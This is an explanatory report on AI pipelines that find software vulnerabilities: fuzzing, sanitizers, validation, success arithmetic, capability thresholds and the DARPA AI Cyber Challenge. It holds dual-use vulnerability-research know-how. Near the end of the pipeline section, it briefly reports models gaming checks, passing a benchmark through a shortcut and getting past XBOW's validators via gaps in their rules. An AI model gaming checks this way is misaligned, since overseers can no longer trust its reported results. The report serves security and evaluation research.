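# AI pipelines that found software vulnerabilities before language model evaluations flagged the capability

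## Models, harnesses, pipelines and the question of what to forecast

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that lets an attacker make it do something its makers never intended, such as reveal private data or run the attacker's code. Security researchers have long looked for vulnerabilities by reading code and running automatic tools on it. Since 2024, some have combined these tools with large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text that produce text and code in response to a prompt), using the tools to check what the models propose. The combined systems have found real, previously unreported vulnerabilities. The best-known systems came from Google's Big Sleep project, the security company XBOW, and the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025.

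While teams were building AI pipelines to find software vulnerabilities, AI developers and outside testers were measuring how good language models were at the same work, partly to decide when a model needed stronger safeguards. If the pipelines had the capability well before those tests detected it, the tests gave late warning. Whether that happened depends a good deal on how "capability" and "model" are defined.

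### One missing check

Suppose a photo viewer displays the caption inside an image file. The file's first byte gives the caption's length, and the program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the caption itself. This invented fragment, in the language C, does the displaying:

```c
unsigned char n = file[0];      /* length given in the file: 0 to 255 */
char caption[64];
load_caption(file, caption);    /* copies in at most 64 bytes */
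for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    show(caption[i]);           /* nothing stops i at 64 */
```

The programmer forgot a bounds check, a line that rejects any length above 64. If the first byte is 200, the loop runs past the end of the caption and displays the next 136 bytes in memory. MITRE's catalogue of common software weaknesses lists this fault as an out-of-bounds read (*CWE-125*). Heartbleed, a 2014 example in CVE Find's *CWE-125 Details*, also began with a wrong length value and could expose private cryptographic keys.

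The caption bug is a vulnerability from the day the programmer writes it, even if nobody ever exploits it. CERT/CC, which coordinates the reporting of software flaws, quotes a definition from the US standards institute NIST that requires only that a weakness "could be exploited or triggered". If the maintainers do not know about the bug when somebody finds it, it is a zero-day. NIST's glossary entry for *zero day attack* covers only attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities, but researchers use "zero-day" for the vulnerability itself, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

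Static analysis examines code for faults without running it. A static analyser could trace `n` from the file to the loop and report that nothing checks it along the way. It could just as easily give the same warning about a safe program whose check is in another function, so a person has to sort the real reports from the false ones.

Fuzzing, by contrast, runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. Of the 256 possible first bytes, 191 are above 64, so a fuzzer would trigger the caption bug almost at once. If every valid file had to start with a fixed four-byte code, purely random bytes would match it only about once in four billion tries. Real fuzzers do much better by altering valid sample files and keeping the variants that reach new code, but they can still take a long time to find a bug. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025), a large benchmark built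 from real vulnerabilities, cites a median of 324 days for fuzzing tools to reveal a vulnerability in the projects that OSS-Fuzz covers. OSS-Fuzz is Google's continuous fuzzing service, and it has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities since 2016.

The fuzzer can also miss the bug, because the viewer may show 136 characters of rubbish and carry on. To catch such errors, the compiler can build in a sanitizer, which is extra instrumentation that stops the program with an error report at the first illegal memory access. Clang's widely used *AddressSanitizer* catches out-of-bounds accesses and the use of memory that the program has already released, and typically makes the program run at half speed.

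The image file whose first byte is 200 is then a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the fault. Anyone can run the program on that file again and watch the sanitizer stop it. Many papers use the older term "proof of concept" for the same thing.

### From a single call to a pipeline

The simplest way to use a language model on the caption code is to paste in the fragment and ask what is wrong with it. A model used this way, with only text going in and text coming out, is a bare language model. It may well detect that nothing limits `n`, but it cannot open the file that contains `load_caption`, and the setup has no way to check whether a plausible answer is correct.

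A harness is the code around one model that gives it tools, a loop and a budget. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result; tools for perceiving and changing something outside itself; management of what enters and leaves the model's limited context; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that does not depend on the model's obedience. Coding products such as Claude Code and Codex CLI meet all four. Inside one of them, a model can read the rest of the viewer's source, build the program, write a test image, run it, look at the output and try again. (Testers also use "harness" for the software that sets a benchmark's tasks and marks the answers, which is a different thing.)

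A specialised harness keeps the loop but uses tools chosen for the task. For vulnerability research, those are a debugger, a copy of the program built with sanitizers, and perhaps a way to find everything that calls a given function.

In a pipeline, model calls are one component among several. Fuzzers may run continuously while a model writes small programs that generate better inputs for them. A static analyser may list suspicious places for a model to look at. A validator, usually an ordinary program, reruns every claimed proof of vulnerability and discards those that fail. DARPA uses the term "cyber reasoning system" for a fully autonomous pipeline that also repairs what it finds. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest, found that most of the finalists combined a fuzzing line with a model-led line. A system like that might find the caption bug with its fuzzer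 alone, so a pipeline's find can't automatically be credited to its model.

Most evaluations of "the model" do not sit cleanly at the bare end of this scale. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether models can attack V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and labels one of its set-ups the "bare model". The model in that set-up has six tools, one of which can run any command, along with debuggers, several ready-built copies of the target and up to 300 turns. It is "bare" in the sense that every model gets the same plain equipment. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) explicitly reports each result for a model and harness together, such as Claude Mythos Preview with Claude Code or GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI.

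A benchmark score depends on the harness as well as the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored anywhere from 33.6% to 53.6% on the same coding benchmark, depending on the harness. Changing the model matters at least as much. In a single harness, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. These are tests of programming rather than security, but there is no obvious reason for security work to be different. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes set-ups in which the harness performs every critical step, so that strong and weak models score the same. It concludes that a score cannot be interpreted unless it is reported with its level of scaffolding (another word for the harness). Whether a model is "bare" is therefore a matter of degree, and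 readers need to check which harness produced each score.

### Four milestones

"AI can find vulnerabilities" may refer to at least four different achievements.

The easiest task is to recognise a known flaw in supplied code, because someone else has already found the relevant lines. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased as discoveries by its much stronger Mythos Preview. Even if this is true, it is little evidence of how well those models can search for vulnerabilities. Wireshark, one of the projects in DARPA's final, has 4.9 million lines of code, and finding five suspicious lines among them is a different task from judging those five. A model that answered "vulnerable" every time would also pass a recognition test that included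 no safe code.

Finding an unknown flaw in a real project is the milestone that gets press coverage. CyberGym's Level 0 setting tests for this by giving the agent (a model in a harness) the code and no hint about what is wrong. When Wang and colleagues ran agents this way on 431 open-source projects, they found 25 zero-days. Few standing benchmarks measure this skill, and Epoch AI judged in June 2026 that every existing test of finding vulnerabilities in source code was saturated, meaning that scores were at or near the maximum. The main evidence is therefore the number of flaws found in real projects, which also rises when people spend more on searching. Epoch AI could not rule out that higher spending explained part of the jump in reported vulnerabilities after Mythos Preview was released to selected organisations in April 2026.

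The next step, and CyberGym's main task, is to prove the flaw with an input that triggers it. The agent receives the code and a written description of the vulnerability, and has to produce an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. Human experts need around five hours to do this from a public report. The best combinations of model and harness in the original study solved about 20% of the 1,507 cases, but by June 2026 Epoch AI considered the benchmark essentially saturated. Finding and proving can come in either order. A fuzzer produces the triggering input first, and someone must then work out which line is at fault, while a person or machine reading the code starts with a suspicious line and has to find an input that triggers the flaw.

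The last milestone is a working attack. A crash alone is usually just a nuisance. The caption bug would help an attacker only if those 136 bytes happened to contain a secret and the attacker had some way to read them, and running code of the attacker's choosing would take much more. Lee and Brumley list 16 steps, from merely executing the faulty lines, through a crash and control over parts of memory, to running arbitrary code. They object that earlier benchmarks counted the crash as success. Each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks gives the agent a proof of vulnerability, which it must turn into an attack that retrieves a protected secret. The strongest pair, Mythos Preview with Claude Code, succeeded on 157 tasks within a two-hour limit and with standard defences switched off. The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that they estimated only about 60 to 70% of the tasks allow such an attack at all,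 which means the pair succeeded on roughly 25 to 29% of the tasks where one was possible.

An overall score can hide which of these milestones an agent has reached. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes a benchmark of 72 real vulnerabilities that partly solves this problem by testing agents in two modes. The agent either does the full task or receives a description of the flaw and only has to build the attack. An agent that fails the full task but succeeds with the description probably had trouble finding the flaw.

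### What crosses a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer or evaluator has said would call for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes an "if-then" structure in which a developer adds safeguards or holds a model back if the model shows an ability that could enable extreme harm. The Forum sees developers converging on such rules in three areas, including advanced cyber threats. An earlier brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), notes that capability thresholds are the most common kind, but that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk.

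These rules mostly cover models. The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". This is practical because a developer controls its model but not what others build around it. An attacker, however, has no reason to care whether the model or the fuzzer finds a vulnerability.

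The predicted date for reaching a capability threshold depends on the harness. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted when the best models would solve 90% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, by extrapolating from release date to general ability and from general ability to benchmark score. The central estimate was June 2027 for models in a plain harness with two command shells and a file editor, and December 2026 for models in the best harnesses on record. On a coding benchmark the gap was much wider, with estimates of January 2028 for the plain harness and March 2026 for the best ones. The estimates differ because of elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability.

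Both forecast dates for Cybench turned out to be too late. Section 3 of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the report on the model's test results, gives scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on 35 of the 40 puzzles. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out recent gains from letting models compute for longer before they answer. To judge the two forecasts separately, one would also need to know whether Anthropic's set-up was closer to the plain harness or to the tuned ones.

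ExploitBench has a smaller example of this. GPT-5.5 fell short of running arbitrary code on V8 with the same equipment as the other models, but managed it on one bug when Lee and Brumley put it in OpenAI's own harness. Whether GPT-5.5 crossed a threshold of "arbitrary code execution on V8" would therefore depend on the harness. One bug out of 41 is weak evidence, and Mythos Preview reached that level on 18 bugs with the uniform equipment, so the harness may matter less for a strong enough model. A forecaster still has to choose the forecasting unit in advance, meaning whether the forecast is about when a model, a model with a stated harness, or a whole system will cross the threshold.

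The question is whether the pipelines of 2024 and after reached these milestones before evaluations of models reported the matching abilities, and if so, how long before. Answering it requires comparing zero-days with zero-days and working attacks with working attacks, and working out how much of each result came from the model and how much from the fuzzers, validators and engineering around it. The answer affects whether a forecast of dangerous cyber capability should be about a model, a model with a fixed harness, or the best working system anyone has.

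## How a pipeline turns unreliable guesses into confirmed vulnerabilities

Language models without tools can find real vulnerabilities, but most of what they report may be wrong. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of Linux kernel code containing a flaw he had already found by hand, and ran the same prompt 100 times. By his count, o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no bug in 66 and reported something false in 28 (the figures add up to 102). When he supplied about 12,000 lines instead, o3 found the known flaw only once, although the other runs found a zero-day. He put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

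Reading fifty reports to find one real flaw is slow work for an expert. In a comment under the post, Heelan argued that a model could produce 99% nonsense and still be useful, provided that some mechanism verified its answers. Much of a pipeline exists to supply that mechanism. Designs vary and some merge or skip steps, but the work usually runs through six stages:

| Stage | Goes in | Comes out | Usual tool |
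|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | a whole project | a ranked list of files or functions | a model or static analyser |
| Proposing flaws | the chosen code | suspected flaws, each with a location | a model or static analyser |
| Making triggering inputs | a suspected flaw, or just a program to test | candidate input files | a model, a fuzzer or both |
| Confirming by execution | an input and an instrumented program | a crash report, or nothing | sanitizers |
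| Removing duplicates | all the crash reports | one entry per underlying flaw | comparison of crashes, trial patches |
| Ranking for human review | distinct flaws | a short, ordered list | a model, then a person |

### From a whole project to a list of suspicions

A large project doesn't fit into a model's limited context, so the pipeline has to choose which code to examine first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method in which Claude rates every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that parses raw data from the internet might get a 5. Separate agents then start on the highest-rated files, one agent per file, which makes hundreds of them less likely to report the same bug. In the photo viewer with the missing bounds check, the file that reads captions should rank well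 above the one that sets the menu colours. If the rating is wrong, the budget may run out before any agent opens the flawed file, and the output won't show that the file was missed.

The next stage searches the chosen code for suspected flaws. Static analysers can do this with little computation, but they tend to issue a warning whenever they can't prove that an operation is safe. The security company Theori (2025) used an analyser called Infer in RoboDuck, its entry in DARPA's contest, and estimated that around 99.9% of Infer's warnings were false. Theori also had language models read the code, either one function at a time or several files together. The models raised many false alarms too, but they found several bugs that the traditional tools had missed. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports that on real projects, both kinds of detector typically either miss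 nearly everything or overwhelm the user with false alarms.

RoboDuck therefore scored reports of possible vulnerabilities before spending much on any of them. A model first answered "likely" or "unlikely" for each report, and the system used the model's probability for that word as the score, at a cost of about $0.001 per report. Only the top 20% went on to an agent that could browse the source code, at about $0.50 each. For 10,000 reports, the scoring costs $10 and the agent costs $1,000, compared with $5,000 for sending every report to the agent. However, the system drops any real flaw that scores in the bottom 80%.

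Proving a warning false is harder than confirming a bug, because it means ruling out every possible execution, while a single execution can prove that a bug exists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a system designed around this difference and tests it on 200 warnings from Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were real bugs. A model reconstructs the context that each warning depends on, and a conventional analysis tool then determines whether the error is impossible in that context. If the analysis is inconclusive, the system keeps the warning. When the researchers let the model make the final decision instead, the system began to dismiss warnings about real bugs.

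### From a suspicion to a crash

To confirm the caption flaw, a pipeline needs an image file that the viewer accepts and whose caption length is above 64. This is much harder with real file formats, which have compressed sections, nested fields and values that must agree with each other. Zhang and colleagues found that the contest teams that used models to produce starting inputs for their fuzzers all had the model write a Python script to generate the file, rather than write the file itself. RoboDuck split the work further. One script handled the format, turning meaningful values such as a username into a valid input, and an agent tested that script in isolation with a debugger. Every later attempt on the same part of the program could reuse the script and focus on the flaw.

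A fuzzer can start without a suspected flaw, and may crash the program in a place that no model or analyser had flagged. Either method typically fails by not producing an input that triggers a real flaw, so the flaw looks the same as a false alarm from the outside.

The confirmation stage runs each input on a copy of the project built with sanitizers and checks the result. A small driver program feeds the input to the part of the project under test. OSS-Fuzz calls this driver a "fuzzing harness", which is unrelated to the harness around a model. In DARPA's final, an input could score by causing a crash, an exception or, where the organisers had configured it, a timeout (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025, *ATLANTIS*). The result doesn't depend on how convincing the model's explanation sounds. But some flaws show up only on a second run, so a check that runs each input once will discard valid proofs,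 as happened in the contest.

### From crashes to reports

A fuzzer left running on the photo viewer might produce thousands of different images that all overrun the same loop. The pipeline has to work out that they share one cause, mainly from the stack trace, the list of functions that were active when the program crashed. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* describes how Buttercup, the security company's contest system, does this. Buttercup drops inputs whose stack traces it has already seen and groups those with similar traces. It then groups inputs that the same patch fixes, since those inputs probably have the same cause, and keeps merging groups as new crashes arrive. Maintainers get duplicate reports of one bug if the comparison is too strict, but if it is too loose, different bugs are merged and someone may fix one and close the report while the others remain.

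People's time is the scarcest resource in the final stages of a pipeline. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), many maintainers already have more reports to sort through and no more time to do it. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of fixed vulnerabilities per Linux kernel release has climbed to nearly 2,000, after several years at roughly 500. One response is to rank vulnerabilities in steps. In a triage of published kernel vulnerabilities that appeared on Openwall (2026), Claude models applied escalating levels of analysis, and each vulnerability dropped out at the cheapest level possible. The pipeline in OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, has a separate stage for judging whether an attacker could exploit a validated flaw. In one run, it validated 948 Linux flaws of a kind that lets an ordinary user gain higher privileges. The run cost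 $1.2 million in model use, or nearly $1,300 per flaw.

Models seem reasonably good at this ranking. Carlini and colleagues had a final agent judge whether each report was "real and interesting", mainly to remove bugs that were technically valid but affected almost nobody. Human experts then reviewed 198 reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. But those 198 reports were the ones the pipeline had rated most severe, so the agreement doesn't show how many serious flaws it ranked too low.

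### Why the parts need each other

Fuzzers are fast and need no understanding of the code, but they stall when progress depends on a condition that random changes rarely satisfy. Suppose every image for the photo viewer ends with a checksum, a number calculated from all the other bytes. Starting from valid sample images no longer helps much, because almost any change will make the checksum wrong, and the viewer will reject the file before reading the caption. A model can read the checksum code and write a script that recalculates the number after each change. The fuzzer can then run that script thousands of times with different contents.

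Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* describes a real case, a memory overflow in a part of the SQLite database that handles zip files. Theori thought fuzzing would be very unlikely to reach it unless aimed at that specific pattern. RoboDuck began with a low-confidence report, and an agent checked the claim and added enough detail to make triggering the overflow easy. RoboDuck also gave its fuzzers every input its agents crafted, and a fuzzer sometimes used them to crash the target before the agent did. An input from a model that almost works can be an excellent starting point for a program that tries small variations very quickly.

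AI audits that only read code, without running it, can also miss flaws. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* explains why with an example from Little CMS, a colour-management library from DARPA's contest, in which the flaw is spread across many separate pieces of the program's execution.

### What repeated attempts can buy

Suppose that one attempt has a probability *p* of finding a particular flaw. It misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

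1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* = 0.01, the rate Heelan saw on the longer code, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of finding the flaw, because the probability that they all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. One success in 100 runs gives only a very rough estimate of *p*. At the 8% he measured on the shorter code, 36 attempts would give the same 95% chance.

This is why a model that nearly always fails can still be worth running, though repeated runs can be expensive. Carlini and colleagues ran their set-up about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

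The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others. Suppose instead that a model finds 10% of flaws with probability 0.1 per attempt and can never find the other 90%. The average success rate is still 0.01, but after 300 attempts the model will have found almost all of the first group and none of the second, which is about 10% of the flaws instead of the 95% given by the formula. Running the same prompt another 300 times will add almost nothing.

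Measurements outside security show the same pattern. In Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a small Llama model solves a set of 128 mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. Ten tries actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirm that the formula holds for each individual problem, and show that a small fraction of very hard problems can make the average success rate rise more slowly with additional tries. Switching to a different model helps only if it fails on different problems. In Iyengar's data, a second model mostly failed on the same ones.

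Glazunov and Brand (2024), two researchers at Google, recommend many separate attempts over a single long one in which the model tests several hypotheses. Separate runs of one model still share its weaknesses, but giving each agent a different file, as Carlini and colleagues did, at least varies the starting point.

The other requirement is a fast way to check reports. In 300 attempts at *p* = 0.01, about three will be right. If 28% of attempts also produce a false report, as in Heelan's first experiment, there will be 84 false reports alongside those three. A person who spent an hour on each report would need more than two working weeks to read them all. If each report came with an input meant to trigger the bug, a computer could usually test them all the same day.

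A check that sometimes accepts wrong answers puts a ceiling on what repetition can achieve, a problem that *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined early on. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that submits one answer, chosen at random from those the check accepts. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes the check, and *s* the chance that it passes at all. The chance of submitting a correct answer after *n* attempts is

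(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ)

As *n* grows, this levels off at *a*/*s*, the share of accepted answers that are correct. If *p* is again 0.01 and the check passes every correct attempt and 1% of the wrong ones, the limit is about 50%. If the check passes only 0.1% of the wrong ones, the limit rises to 91%. Past a certain point, spending money on a better check helps more than spending it on further attempts.

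### What a filter does to 500 false alarms

The second calculation covers a whole project. Suppose the project has 10,000 functions, five of which contain a real flaw. A model flags 60% of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. An execution check then confirms half of the correct flags and 0.1% of the false ones. These rates are invented but plausible.

| | Real flaws | False alarms | Share that is real |
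|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 5 | 9,995 | 0.05% |
| Flagged by the model | 3 | about 500 | 0.6% |
| Confirmed by execution | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% |

The model is fairly accurate, but real flaws are so rare that most of its reports are false alarms and the list is useless. Dolan-Gavitt illustrates this in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk about XBOW's system, with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Only about 1% of the people who test positive have the disease.

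The execution check separates real flaws from false alarms much better than the model does. The model is 12 times as likely to flag a flawed function as a sound one (60% against 5%), while the check is 500 times as likely to confirm a true suspicion as a false one (50% against 0.1%). The check is so selective because, when a suspicion is false, there is usually no input that triggers the supposed flaw. If the viewer's loop really did stop at 64, no caption length could push it past the end and cause a crash, however persuasive the bug report was.

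A second model acting as judge has no such anchor. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 1.8 real flaws and 25 false alarms, a decent improvement. But if half of the code that misled the first model also misled the second, 250 false alarms would remain, and the share of real flaws would rise only from 0.6% to 0.7%. Such shared mistakes are common. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model judges.

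For memory errors, the assumed 0.1% may be too pessimistic. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 sanitizer-checked bugs that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, sent to the makers of the Firefox browser were genuine. They focused on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify, so the result may not hold for other kinds of flaw.

The list is now cleaner, but the pipeline has missed 3.5 of the five flaws on average. Repetition can recover some of them. Suppose the model reads every function three times, with independent errors, and the pipeline tests anything flagged at least once. The model then catches 4.7 of the five flaws and raises about 1,430 false alarms. After the check, 2.3 real flaws remain, up from 1.5, along with 1.4 false ones, so the share of real flaws falls from 75% to 62%.

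### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Many flaws never cause a crash. If a web shop shows one customer's invoices to another, the program is running as written, so a sanitizer detects no error. Dolan-Gavitt counts such access-control and business-logic flaws among those that are inherently hard to validate automatically, although a secret planted in the victim's account can catch some of them. If two of the three flaws that the model flagged were of this type, the expected number of confirmed flaws would drop from 1.5 to 0.5, and the final list would not show that any were missing.

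Using the wrong sanitizer has the same effect. Suppose the photo viewer does have its bounds check, but an image file gives its caption length as 60 characters and supplies only ten. The loop stays within its 64 bytes and displays 50 bytes of whatever was in that memory before. AddressSanitizer reports nothing, because every access is within bounds. MemorySanitizer looks for this kind of fault, the use of memory that the program never filled in. A third tool, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, covers faults such as certain arithmetic overflows, and most teams in DARPA's final missed a flaw that needed it. A pipeline therefore has to build and run several versions of each project.

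The table is also based on the assumption that the check's errors are independent of the model's, which may not be true. For example, a model might wrongly report that a certain function can receive a negative length. If the same model writes the driver program for the test, it may repeat the mistake by calling the function directly with a negative length. This can cause a real crash, even though the rest of the project never passes such a value. Drivers written by the project's developers avoid much of this problem, but they reach only the code that the developers thought to test.

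Static analysis can spread mistakes in a similar way. Many pipelines give the analyser's output to the model as evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) observes that evaluations of these systems measure only the final result, without separately testing how the model treats wrong evidence. If the model tends to defer to the analyser, its agreement may not be independent confirmation.

Finally, a model can satisfy the check without finding the intended flaw. Glazunov and Brand found that some test programs in a benchmark from Meta stopped whenever one function read a character that was not a letter or a digit, and the benchmark counted this as a successful crash. When they removed that shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's best score in their harness fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Dolan-Gavitt describes three times when a model got past one of XBOW's validators through a gap in its rules. Repeated attempts make this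 more likely, because the first formula applies to loopholes as well as to flaws. If each run has a 1% chance of finding a loophole, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 runs will find one.

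## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted flaws in real open-source software so that they could count how many the pipelines missed as well as how many they found. The number missed is unknown when a pipeline searches a real project without planted flaws. DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, a US agency for health research, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied credits for models and computing.

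### The semifinal and the SQLite bug

Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from the semifinal in August 2024 to the final. DARPA (2024) tested every entry on the same five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite, the automation server Jenkins and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. Together, the entries found 22 of the flaws planted in these projects and repaired 15. Each finalist received $2 million.

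One system also found a bug that the organisers had not planted. Atlantis, built by Team Atlanta (a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities), found it in SQLite's text-search module. Users of this module can set options as pairs of a name and a value, such as `case_sensitive 1`. The code steps through the options two at a time and assumes that every name has a value. This statement gives a name alone:

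```sql
CREATE VIRTUAL TABLE t USING fts5(s, tokenize='trigram case_sensitive');
```

SQLite reads one position past the last option and crashes when it follows the empty pointer there. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* explains that the stray read stays within zero-filled memory that SQLite has already set aside, so it causes a crash rather than a leak. Atlantis took about 15 minutes to build the project, write a patch and test it. SQLite's developers committed their own fix on 6 August 2024, five days before DARPA announced the semifinal results.

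The bug was previously unknown and Atlantis had an input that triggered it, but this was far from a working attack. Team Atlanta concedes that human researchers might call the bug trivial. It earned no points because only planted flaws counted in the semifinal. But according to Georgia Tech, the discovery inspired a Google team to try its own system on SQLite.

Team Atlanta also tried to repair the bug with a single simple prompt, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o the crash log, the triggering statements and the faulty function. Both came close, but Claude's patch prevented the crash without removing the stray read, and GPT-4o's covered only one of the two affected options. Because the prompt contained the faulty function, the test did not measure whether either model could have found the bug.

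### The rules of the final

The scored round of the final began on 26 June 2025, about six weeks before DARPA announced the winners. It ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on Microsoft's cloud and $50,000 on language models. Kim and colleagues of Team Atlanta report that the systems could use the internet only to reach the model providers and whatever they needed to build the software.

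The organisers set two kinds of search task. In 16 of the 48 scored challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole project. In the other 32, it received a set of changes to a project and had six hours to find flaws that those changes introduced. The changes that contained planted flaws ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines. Of the 63 planted flaws, 33 were in whole projects and 30 in changes. To keep the answers out of models' training data, the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old vulnerabilities.

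All 48 challenges came with the driver programs and build instructions that OSS-Fuzz uses. This spared the systems some tedious preparatory work that a researcher starting on an unfamiliar project would have to do. (Five more challenges had no drivers, and the organisers left them out of the scoring.)

A proof of vulnerability earned up to two points and a patch up to six. Systems could earn up to one point for judging whether a static analyser's warning was correct, and up to seven for grouping the proof, patch and warning that belonged to the same flaw. They could lose up to seven points for a wrong grouping. The value of proofs, patches and judgements gradually fell to half by the deadline.

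The organisers then multiplied each challenge's total by an accuracy factor. If *r* is the share of a system's submissions that were correct, the factor is

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. The formula allowed some speculative submissions with little penalty, but penalized a system more if most of its submissions were invalid.

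The final ranking is a poor guide to which system was best at finding flaws, because patches earned far more points than proofs of vulnerability. Only about a fifth of the winner's points came from finding flaws.

### Four ways to combine models with fuzzers

Team Atlanta built Atlantis as an ensemble, partly so that one failure could not stop the whole system. Three separate systems searched for flaws, and their developers deliberately shared little between them. Atlantis-C rebuilt each project with extensive instrumentation, ran several fuzzers in parallel and used models to write starting inputs and suggest alterations. Atlantis-Java concentrated on calls to functions that an attacker could exploit, such as those that run system commands. Atlantis-Multilang used no special instrumentation and relied more on models, which worked out input formats, traced calls through the code and wrote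 inputs.

Multilang produced 84 of the 118 verified proofs in the logs that Kim and colleagues analysed, though those logs are incomplete. Multilang also included its own fuzzers, so the models don't account for all 84.

Buttercup, built by the security company Trail of Bits, followed fixed workflows of small, well-defined steps and called a model only where conventional tools fell short. Its engineers thought mid-tier models would be enough for these steps and avoided expensive reasoning models. Buttercup mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Trail of Bits describes three uses for them in discovery: writing starting inputs for the fuzzers, writing further inputs to reach a chosen function, and looking for vulnerabilities directly, which was the most expensive of the three. Buttercup's models took in about three times as much text as Atlantis's but cost nearly 30% less.

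Theori's engineers had plenty of experience with fuzzing, but they designed RoboDuck around language model agents and kept fuzzing and static analysis as backup. The agent that wrote proofs could not read the source code directly. It sent questions to a second agent that could read the code, and had a third run the debugger when an input failed. Three models worked on each proof in parallel, and once one succeeded, RoboDuck stopped the other two.

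Theori deliberately gave RoboDuck's agents narrow tools. Its *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent with an ordinary command line that searches the Linux source for the word "main" and gets back nine megabytes of text, far more than fits in its context. RoboDuck's agents instead had one tool that returned the definition of a named function and another that listed the places where a name appeared. If the name appeared in too many places, the second tool returned an error with a request for a narrower search. Theori spent more time choosing these tools than on any other part of developing the agents.

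BugBuster, by the team 42-b3yond-6ug, found flaws mainly with fuzzers and program analysis, and used models in supporting roles such as writing starting inputs. Its model use cost about $1,100 over the whole final, including writing patches.

| System | Final score | Flaws found | Computing ($1,000s) | Models ($1,000s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 43 | 73.9 | 29.4 |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 28 | 18.5 | 21.1 |
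| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 34 | 20.3 | 11.5 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 | 63.2 | 12.2 |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 28 | 54.9 | 2.9 |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | 41 | 38.7 | 1.1 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 7.1 | 0.6 |

Kim and colleagues reported the numbers of flaws, and Zhang and colleagues reported the scores and spending. Kim and colleagues present the flaws as a share of the planted ones, but their numbers match each team's number of accepted proofs in Zhang and colleagues' data, so they may include a few real flaws too.

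### One set of results, several sets of figures

The contest's programme manager presented the first totals at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2025. According to Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the seven systems together had found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA later reviewed the results and reduced the number of planted flaws to 63, without changing the other two counts. Both sets of percentages are still in circulation:

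| | First announcement | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 70 | 63 |
| Planted flaws that at least one system found | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
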